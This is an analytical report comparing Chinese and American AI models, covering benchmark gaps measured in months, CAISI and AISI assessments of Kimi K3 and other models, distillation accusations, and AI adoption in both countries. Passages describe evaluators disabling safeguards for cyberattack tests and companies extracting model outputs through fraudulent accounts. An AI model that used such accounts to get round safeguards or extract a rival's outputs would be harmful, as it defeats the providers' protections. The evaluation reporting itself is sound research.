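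CAISI gets one score from many tests using item response theory, a method from the design of exams. A percentage of correct answers depends on how hard the questions were. Item response theory instead estimates a capability level for every model and a difficulty for every task at the same time, by searching for the values that best explain which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so the formula has the same form as Arena's, with a task in place of the opponent:

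chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*difficulty* − *level*)/400))

CAISI's estimates were 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Putting those levels into the formula gives these chances of success on three imaginary tasks:

| Difficulty of the task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 95% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% | 24% |
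| 1,400 | 31% | 9% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 would score 14 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a test of easy tasks and 58 points higher on a test of medium tasks, even though the difference in their ability is the same in both cases. A shrinking gap on an old benchmark may therefore mean only that the benchmark has become easy for both countries' models.

CAISI estimates a Chinese model's lag by finding an American model of similar capability and comparing their release dates. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it had selected, suggested a lag of only about two months.

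The gap varied greatly by subject. The table also includes GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that CAISI tested two months later (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity puzzles | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 42% |
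| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics competitions | 100% | 97% | 99% |

The Chinese models had almost caught up in mathematics, although all three models scored so close to full marks that the test could hardly have shown a gap. The Chinese models were far behind in cybersecurity and on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI keeps private.

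CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity alone, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about four months before it.

The fall in the gap from eight months to six in a single quarter is weak evidence that China is catching up rapidly. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored nearly the same on every test they shared except the cybersecurity puzzles. CAISI's July assessment also left out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had been 33 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. Some of the two-month improvement may therefore come from the change of tests.

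CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the strongest Chinese model of late 2025, was weaker than Claude Opus 4 at cybersecurity and software engineering tasks that take many steps. CAISI did not estimate the lag in months, but Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November, so the lag on those tasks was more than five months. In one mathematics competition, however, Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5, scoring 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%.

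CAISI has not published an estimate of how far Kimi K3 lags behind American models overall. Its joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only cybersecurity. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind overall, with a minimum of four.

### Artificial Analysis and other leaderboards

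Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one index. On November 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index, 18 points more than the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47 (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

The gap was much smaller in September, when the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader. That figure comes from a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Artificial Analysis replaced its set of tests later that month. Points on the old and new versions aren't the same size, so subtracting one gap from the other doesn't show how far China has fallen back.

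The index can still give a rough minimum for the lag. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on the new version in September. If Artificial Analysis has kept the same tests since then, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47 in late November, was at least two months behind. The true lag is probably longer, because an older American model may have passed 47 well before September.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the gap on this index had stayed fairly constant over a longer period up to May 2026, while CAISI's chart showed a widening gap.

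Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, found a far smaller gap in October. Chinese models were 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% comes from LiveBench, a benchmark on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

Dividing these scores makes more sense than dividing Elo ratings, because zero on LiveBench means a model earned no points. The percentage gap still depends on whether we compare points earned or points missed. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's earned 3% fewer points but missed 14% more. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, so the American lead was clearer in the number of strong models than in the best scores.

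Dividing the Artificial Analysis scores in the same way gives a gap of 28%, less than two months after Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3%. Newer models account for some of the difference, but the two figures also come from different tests. Converting either percentage into months would require a history of American scores on the same test.

The shortest recent estimate given in months comes from Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, quotes Zhang as putting the gap at two to three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough, but the estimate is not accompanied by a test.

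### Open-weight models are not the same as Chinese models

Press reports often treat the lag between open-weight and closed models as the gap between China and the United States. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Epoch AI found that, from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight ECI points behind the best closed ones.

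The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the scores each time. If an open-weight model beats a closed one in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counts the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

The US–China rule also gives a lag of six months for the same period. This agreement is unsurprising, because Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models of early 2026. But the two measures can differ. A strong open-weight model from an American company would shorten the open-weight lag without any progress in China. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models for download, the open-weight lag would grow even if China kept pace.

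Some leading Chinese models are already closed. In Stanford's figures for March 2026, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% and the best Chinese one by 2.7%. The best Chinese model therefore rated higher than the best open one, so it must have been closed.

The two lags differed more in the past. Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, less than half its estimate of the US–China lag over almost the same period. Different rules for measuring the two lags may explain some of this, and American companies such as Meta also released open-weight models in those years.

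Mozilla's report also puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on METR's 50% time horizons. By Mozilla's estimate, the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a model 4.4 months behind can handle tasks about 57% as long. Mozilla campaigns for open models and calls its report partly advocacy, but Tom's Hardware points out that the estimate is in line with Epoch AI's figure of four months.

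In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). In November, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two organizations use different tests, so these results don't show that the lag grew again.

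### The measures side by side

No single measure covers the newest models, gives China's overall lag in months, and has a published method. Artificial Analysis has the most recent scores, while Epoch AI and CAISI have the best-documented estimates of the lag.

| Date of results | Measure | Chinese model | American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI's index | Best on each day | Best on each day | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
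| January to May 2026 | Same rule, with Epoch AI's later scores | Best on each day | Best on each day | About 6 months on average |
| March 2026 | Arena, the basis of Stanford's 2.7% | Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview: 1,464 | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | 39 points, or 56% of votes |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, at the same level | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, at the same level | About 6 months |
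| October 2026 | LiveBench, the basis of Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 81.1 | Anthropic's best model: 83.4 | 2.3 points |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 18 points |
| Late 2026 | Dozens of tests, cited by 80,000 Hours | Best models | Best models | About 6.5 months |

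## Why do evaluators disagree about whether China has caught up?

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Some experts concluded that China had caught up with the United States in AI, while others thought K3 was about six months behind. They mostly looked at the same published scores, but their estimates differed because they trusted different tests and measured K3's lag against different American models. Some also suspect that K3 does better on familiar tests than on new work, perhaps because Moonshot trained it on American models' answers.

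### Weeks or months?

Soon after its release on July 16, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also led Arena's ranking for front-end coding and tied with Sol in the general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He thought the gap, usually estimated at six to eight months, had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Days later he sounded less certain. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't think anybody truly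 knows what's going on".

Moonshot claimed less than Fedasiuk did. In its launch statement, which Clark quotes, the company conceded that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". It had a financial reason to boast, since it was about to tell investors that it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) compared K3's release date with those of the American models that scored just below and just above it, and found very different gaps on two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, those models were Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, released 49 and 37 days before K3. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they were GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, both released more than four months before K3.

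scaling01 also fitted a smooth curve to each country's results and measured how far apart in time the curves were. This makes the result depend less on who released a model most recently. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, gave a rougher judgment of three to five months.

| Basis | K3's lag in July 2026 |
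|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index, nearest American models | 5 to 7 weeks |
| Artificial Analysis's index, fitted curves | 2.9 months |
| Lambert's judgment | 3 to 5 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, fitted curves | 6.1 months |
| Zvi Mowshowitz's judgment | 6 months, and at least 4 |
| FrontierMath alone | More than 7 months |

The ECI is the better guide to general ability, because it uses the results to estimate how hard each test is. Artificial Analysis weights each test by hand, and scaling01 calculates that 58% of the weight goes to agent work and short programming problems. But K3's ECI score of 155.5 was preliminary, and its 90% confidence interval ran up to 158.2. At the top of that range, K3 would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, and the earliest publicly available American model to outscore it would have been less than three months old.

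All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3. scaling01 also estimated that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April for a limited group of users. This estimate is more useful for anyone preparing for China to have a particular American capability, but it depends on the Chinese trend continuing.

By mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). China's lag grows until one of its developers releases a better model, so estimates made in the week of such a release tend to be too favorable.

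Later evaluations haven't resolved the disagreement. Less than eight weeks after Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

### The joint cyber assessment

A week after K3's release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint assessment of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. They used two main tests. One measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known software flaws. The other simulates a company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores on the first test. The table compares K3 with the average of the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks.

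| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the exploit benchmark | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited at the most serious level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 closed about 15% of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models on the exploit benchmark, and about a third of the gap on the simulated network attack. It completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since a model that succeeds once in ten could have a true success rate of up to 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders.

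The institutes didn't convert these results into months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had done so for earlier models, and it is the source of the estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from the simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

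DeepSeek V4 Pro also fell further behind on longer work. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old American model that wasn't among the best even when it was released. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

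### Which tests, and on what terms?

A company can make its model look better than it is overall by choosing which accurate scores to publish. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Of these tests, 24 covered images or agent work. None covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious test of mathematics. Moonshot left out FrontierMath, on which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

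Developers can also tailor a model to public tests by training it on similar problems or adjusting it until its score rises. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with K3's developer, thought K3 showed signs of this because it was brittle in ways its scores didn't reflect. Ethan Mollick, who doesn't work for a competitor, also complained that people were judging K3 on tests that had become too easy instead of giving it very hard problems.

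Private tests avoid this problem, but readers have to trust whoever runs them. This is less of a concern for the cyber assessment because the exploit benchmark, on which K3 did so badly, is public. It comes from Carnegie Mellon University, and anyone with access to K3 can check the score.

Limits on computing can hide what a model can do. AISI and CAISI stopped each network attempt after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task on a test of extended office work, almost three times as many as Moonshot's previous model, and took about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5. Because K3 uses so many tokens on long tasks, a higher limit might have improved its result on the network.

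AISI checked for this on its short tasks, though only for the earlier models. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million didn't change which American models the Chinese ones matched. AISI thinks its setup still slightly understates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Moonshot's settings probably had the opposite effect. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot ran all its tests at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than Fable or Sol would on similar tests.

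Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out cost. AISI estimates that a full network attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude, a user could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model, which would help on tasks where that model sometimes succeeds.

AISI and CAISI also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which block many cyber requests in the public versions. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison therefore shows which country's companies have built the more capable models, rather than what an ordinary user could get from each one. With the American safeguards on, K3 would be much closer to the American models or even ahead.

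### Models that few people can use

The estimate of five to seven weeks depends on treating Claude Fable 5 as the first American model better than K3. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 100 days before K3 came out. Its staff had been using a version since February 24, 142 days before K3's release. Mowshowitz considers K3 solidly behind Mythos Preview. If he is right, the lag was at least 3.3 months counting from the announcement, or 4.7 months if the February version was already as good.

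scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished training GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and that nobody would be talking about China catching up if those models were out. The companies released both within seven weeks, which explains some of K3's fall to ninth place. American companies may also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 guesses could add another month to the true gap. Moonshot didn't submit K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review.

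Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so counting unreleased American models but only released Chinese ones will exaggerate the gap. Outsiders know less about unreleased Chinese models than about American ones. METR, for example, has examined internal models at Anthropic.

### Can an American agency judge fairly?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so the US government is grading a rival country's products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the K3 assessment when he said that the United States still leads. CAISI also decides which tests count toward its overall score and keeps some of them private. Outsiders can't repeat the tests it runs on American models with their safeguards off. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, one of the longest estimated gaps of 2026.

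AISI's results are the best available check on that estimate. On cyber tasks alone, AISI estimated that the same DeepSeek model lagged by between five months and more than seven. Both agencies found that GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together, so AISI's results aren't fully independent confirmation. But Epoch AI, which is not part of any government, found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and Moonshot itself says that K3 trails.

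CAISI has also published results that favor China, such as near-equal scores in mathematics. In its K3 assessment, it disclosed that the model's overall cyber score came from the exploit benchmark alone, so it was less certain than other models' scores.

It is also unclear which answer an American official would prefer. Evidence of a large lead makes American companies look good, while evidence of a small one helps people who want stricter export controls or lighter regulation. Qian thinks people in Washington overreact to selective evidence that China is winning. Lambert sees the opposite bias among AI commentators, many of whom have an incentive to play down open-weight models. CAISI is probably right that Chinese models are behind, but its estimates in months, like everyone else's, depend on the choice of tests and of American models for comparison.

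### What is distillation, and how much did it help?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many requests, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. This saves the cost of working out good solutions or paying experts to write them. AI companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

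In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. Lawfare notes that Google reported a separate attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

The most serious accusation came on September 8, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

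The agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. They describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and think leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage it but don't direct it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the agencies acknowledge distillation has legitimate uses. It also notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over the material those companies trained on.

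China had already rejected a similar accusation from the White House in April. Its embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*) and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights" (TechRadar, *Extraction and distillation*).

Few people who follow these models closely think distillation explains most of K3's ability. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doesn't believe K3's performance can be "explained away by distillation", although OpenAI is one of the companies making the accusations. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little, and points to Moonshot's own technical work. Moonshot says changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Mowshowitz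 gives distillation a larger role but considers it "nothing close to the whole story".

The scale of the alleged copying fits these judgments. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, so even billions of distilled tokens would be a small share. They could still matter in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and use tools. Mowshowitz reports Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3 was about eight months behind in pre-training, the earlier stage of learning from text, and closer in post-training. Distillation would explain that pattern, but so would a shortage of chips for pre-training combined with great skill at post-training.

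### Do distilled models do worse on new tasks?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who made the April accusation, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). A common version of this claim is that such models copy good answers to familiar problems but struggle with unfamiliar ones.

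The gap in percentage points between two models' scores depends on how hard the test is, so it is fairer to compare their odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In CAISI's May results, GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%. Their odds were therefore 78 to 22 and 44 to 56, which makes GPT-5.5's odds 4.5 times as high.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of the odds |
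|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, a public science test | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| PortBench, a private programming test | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |

The American lead was much larger on the private test and the abstract puzzles than on the two well-known public tests, even after allowing for difficulty. That supports the claim, but the comparison covers only four tests. Mistakes in the public tests' answer keys could also have capped GPT-5.5's scores and made its lead there look smaller.

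K3's results are less consistent. Its weakness on FrontierMath and the exploit benchmark fits the claim. But it came second in a benchmark of debates between models and did better than expected on a test of judgment in computational biology, beating Opus and GPT-5.5, according to Mowshowitz. On one private cybersecurity test, it was about level with GPT-5.5, which was then less than three months old. Another security researcher found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his tests.

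The Decoder suggests a more specific explanation for the weak cyber results. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about attacks, so a company that distilled Claude would collect few good examples to learn from. By the same logic, K3 should be weak in biology, because Fable refused most of the requests in the computational biology test, yet K3 did well there. K3 was also especially weak in mathematics, which the safeguards don't block. These results count against the explanation but don't rule it out, because Moonshot may have got its biology examples from other American models.

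Training toward public tests would produce the same pattern as distillation, with high scores on familiar tests and lower ones elsewhere. Telling them apart would require training two models that differ only in whether they learned from answers from American models, then giving both the same unseen tasks. Moonshot could run that experiment, but outsiders don't have its training data.

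## Which country puts AI to more use?

The answer depends on the kind of use. Americans appear to use chatbots more, and American companies earn more from AI. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, and developers around the world download Chinese models more often than American ones. Nobody has yet shown which economy benefits more.

The table gives the closest comparisons for 2025 and 2026. The first row is Microsoft's estimate of how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), reported in The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The web visit figures come from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The robot figures come from two releases by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association: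 *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) and *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 64 using generative AI, early 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Visits to the top chatbot site, December 2025 | 5.7 billion (ChatGPT) | 451 million (DeepSeek) |
| Visits to the top coding assistant, December 2025 | 304 million (GitHub Copilot) | 1.9 million (Baidu's Comate) |
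| Visits to the top AI agent site, December 2025 | 13.5 million (GenSpark) | 189 million (Nano AI) |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Almost 38,500 | 354,000 |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 323 | 193 |

There are no like-for-like figures for the share of firms using AI, for companies' AI revenue or for driverless cars.

### People and firms

The American AI adoption rate was 28.3% in the second half of 2025, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*. It had risen to 33.0% by the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States still ranked only 21st in the world, and the United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, so building the best models doesn't guarantee that a country will use them most.

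The Chinese estimate is much less reliable. Microsoft relies mainly on data from Windows computers and its own products, such as Bing and Copilot, and lacks consolidated data for China. Someone in Shanghai who uses DeepSeek on a phone may not be counted, so the true rate could be far above 16.4%. China also has more than four times as many working-age people as the United States, so even at Microsoft's rate it would have about twice as many users.

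Web traffic supports the American lead in chatbots. Luong cites a study by the research organization RAND, which found that American models received 93% of the world's visits to language-model sites in August 2025. But web visits leave out phone apps and models that companies run on their own computers, which is a common way to use Chinese open-weight models. A product's nationality can also be hard to assign. GenSpark counts as American in the table, but two former executives of the Chinese company Baidu helped found it.

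The closest comparison for firms is growth in AI use. Stanford's AI Index found that firms in China and Europe increased their use of generative AI the most in 2025, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). This doesn't show that Chinese firms now use AI more than American ones, because they may have started from a lower level.

### Revenue and driverless cars

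American AI companies are "far more commercially successful" in direct revenue from their models, according to Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a House of Representatives committee in April. He gave no figures. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $100 billion a year by July, but there is no Chinese total to compare with that.

Revenue also understates how much people use Chinese models, because those models are cheap or free. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although Artificial Analysis gave them the same score. A customer who used both equally would have paid OpenAI four times as much. Luong adds that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. American companies' higher revenue is therefore poor evidence that the United States uses AI more.

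Chan also said that Google's Waymo and Tesla's self-driving software are widely regarded as the world leaders in driverless technology. That is a judgment about quality, and comparing use would require counting driverless trips the same way in both countries.

### Robots

The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in Chinese factories in 2024. The factories installed 20% more in 2025, which was 59% of the world total. The biggest buyers were makers of electronics, cars, and metal goods and machinery, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers provided 55% of the robots.

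The United States, however, has more robots per factory worker. Its factories have two-thirds more per worker than China's, and China ranks only 19th in the world. But China is catching up. Its number of robots per worker rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, or about 20% a year, while North America's rose by about 4% a year. If China kept up that pace and the United States grew at the North American rate, China would overtake the United States around the end of 2029.

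Neither count measures AI use. Many industrial robots repeat the same programmed movements all day, and each counts the same as a robot that uses AI to recognize parts and decide how to pick them up.

Humanoid robots depend more on AI, and China makes more of these too. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 in 2025, and CIW puts the total made by Unitree's rival AgiBot at about 10,000. American makers are mostly still running trials. In one trial, a robot from the company Figure worked for about 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts. But production figures don't show how much useful work the Chinese robots do. People remotely control around 100 of AgiBot's robots for up to 17 hours a day.

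### Chinese models abroad

In August 2025 Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Seven of the ten most downloaded models that November and December were Chinese. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and its chief executive called the model fast, capable and inexpensive, according to Chan. Luong quotes a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who roughly estimated that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. His estimate probably reflects the startups he meets.

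Downloads cover only part of the market, because they leave out closed models. They are also a rough measure of use, since one copy might serve millions of customers while another is never run. The most downloaded model of late 2025 was a small one from ByteDance that writes captions for videos. China's lead in downloads therefore shows that developers often choose its models as a starting point, but not that most AI users outside China use Chinese models.

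Among the general public, Chinese chatbots have done best where American ones are hard to get or too expensive. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found that DeepSeek's use was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and was growing in Africa with help from partners such as Huawei. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which makes it easier for people in poorer countries to use. But JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some Chinese companies have moved away from open models because they cost a lot to develop. If others follow, China could lose influence among foreign developers.

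### What is "AI Plus"?

China's government has made wider use of AI a national policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to bring AI into science, industry, public services, government and international cooperation. Chan lists manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery and education among the sectors it covers.

The State Council's policy document sets a target of more than 70% "penetration" for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Penetration can mean little more than ownership. A phone with a built-in assistant might count even if its owner never uses the assistant, so China could meet the target without much change in how people work.

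The government carries out the policy through several kinds of support, many of them local:

- **Cheaper use:** it subsidizes access to AI models and the purchase of licenses for them.
- **Cheaper supply:** Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centers' electricity bills by up to half.
- **Open models:** local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in developing them.
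- **Data:** a national agency promotes data-sharing, and companies can record data as an asset in their accounts.
- **Robots:** local governments help to run laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

Support doesn't always lead to use. Luong notes that data centers in the three regions with cheap electricity were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. The United States has no similar program for manufacturing. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 focuses more on developing advanced models and building the infrastructure for them.

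### Does China want AGI?

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. He thinks they see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing, that can make many industries more productive. He describes China as running several races: to make models more efficient, to get more people using them, and to put AI into physical machines.

Some of Beijing's decisions fit this view. By May 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but no chips had arrived, according to The Cipher Brief (2026). Beijing was steering companies away from the purchases to support Chinese chipmakers. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have taken the chips. But Beijing could also want AGI and be willing to wait until China can build it without American hardware.

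Chan acknowledges, however, that the companies DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to achieve AGI. In November 2025 a DeepSeek spokesperson predicted that AI would eventually free people from work completely, and that this would "shake society to its core". AI that could do this would be at least as powerful as most definitions of AGI require.

The draft of China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a call to "explore development pathways for general artificial intelligence". Luong explains that in official documents the Chinese term means AI with broad abilities and does not imply human-level intelligence, though translators use both "general AI" and "AGI" for it. But many Chinese researchers do want human-level AI and see work in the physical world as a way to reach it. Mu-ming Poo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that language models must interact with the physical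 world to understand how it works. On this view, putting AI into factories and robots, which can be an alternative to pursuing AGI, is also a way to reach it.

It is also unclear how far China's focus on use is a choice. Its companies have less money and fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, so they might aim for cheap, widely used models regardless of their preferences. Chan's description of current policy is well supported, but it doesn't establish what Beijing would do if AGI looked close. Companies that already want to build AGI would make a change of policy easier.

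### The "Two Loops" argument

Luong argues that China's approach could give it a lasting advantage even if its best models stay behind. Her paper describes two feedback loops.

The first loop is digital. Chinese companies release open models, and other developers download them, adapt them and publish the results. The companies learn from these versions and build better models, which attract more developers. The second loop is in factories, where cheap models let manufacturers use AI in production. This produces data that isn't available on the internet, which developers use to improve the models.

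Small models connect the two loops. A factory that checks products for faults can train a small open model on pictures from its production line and run it on cheap hardware, so it doesn't need a frontier model. In a paper that Luong cites, Nvidia researchers argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in an AI agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost.

The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones:

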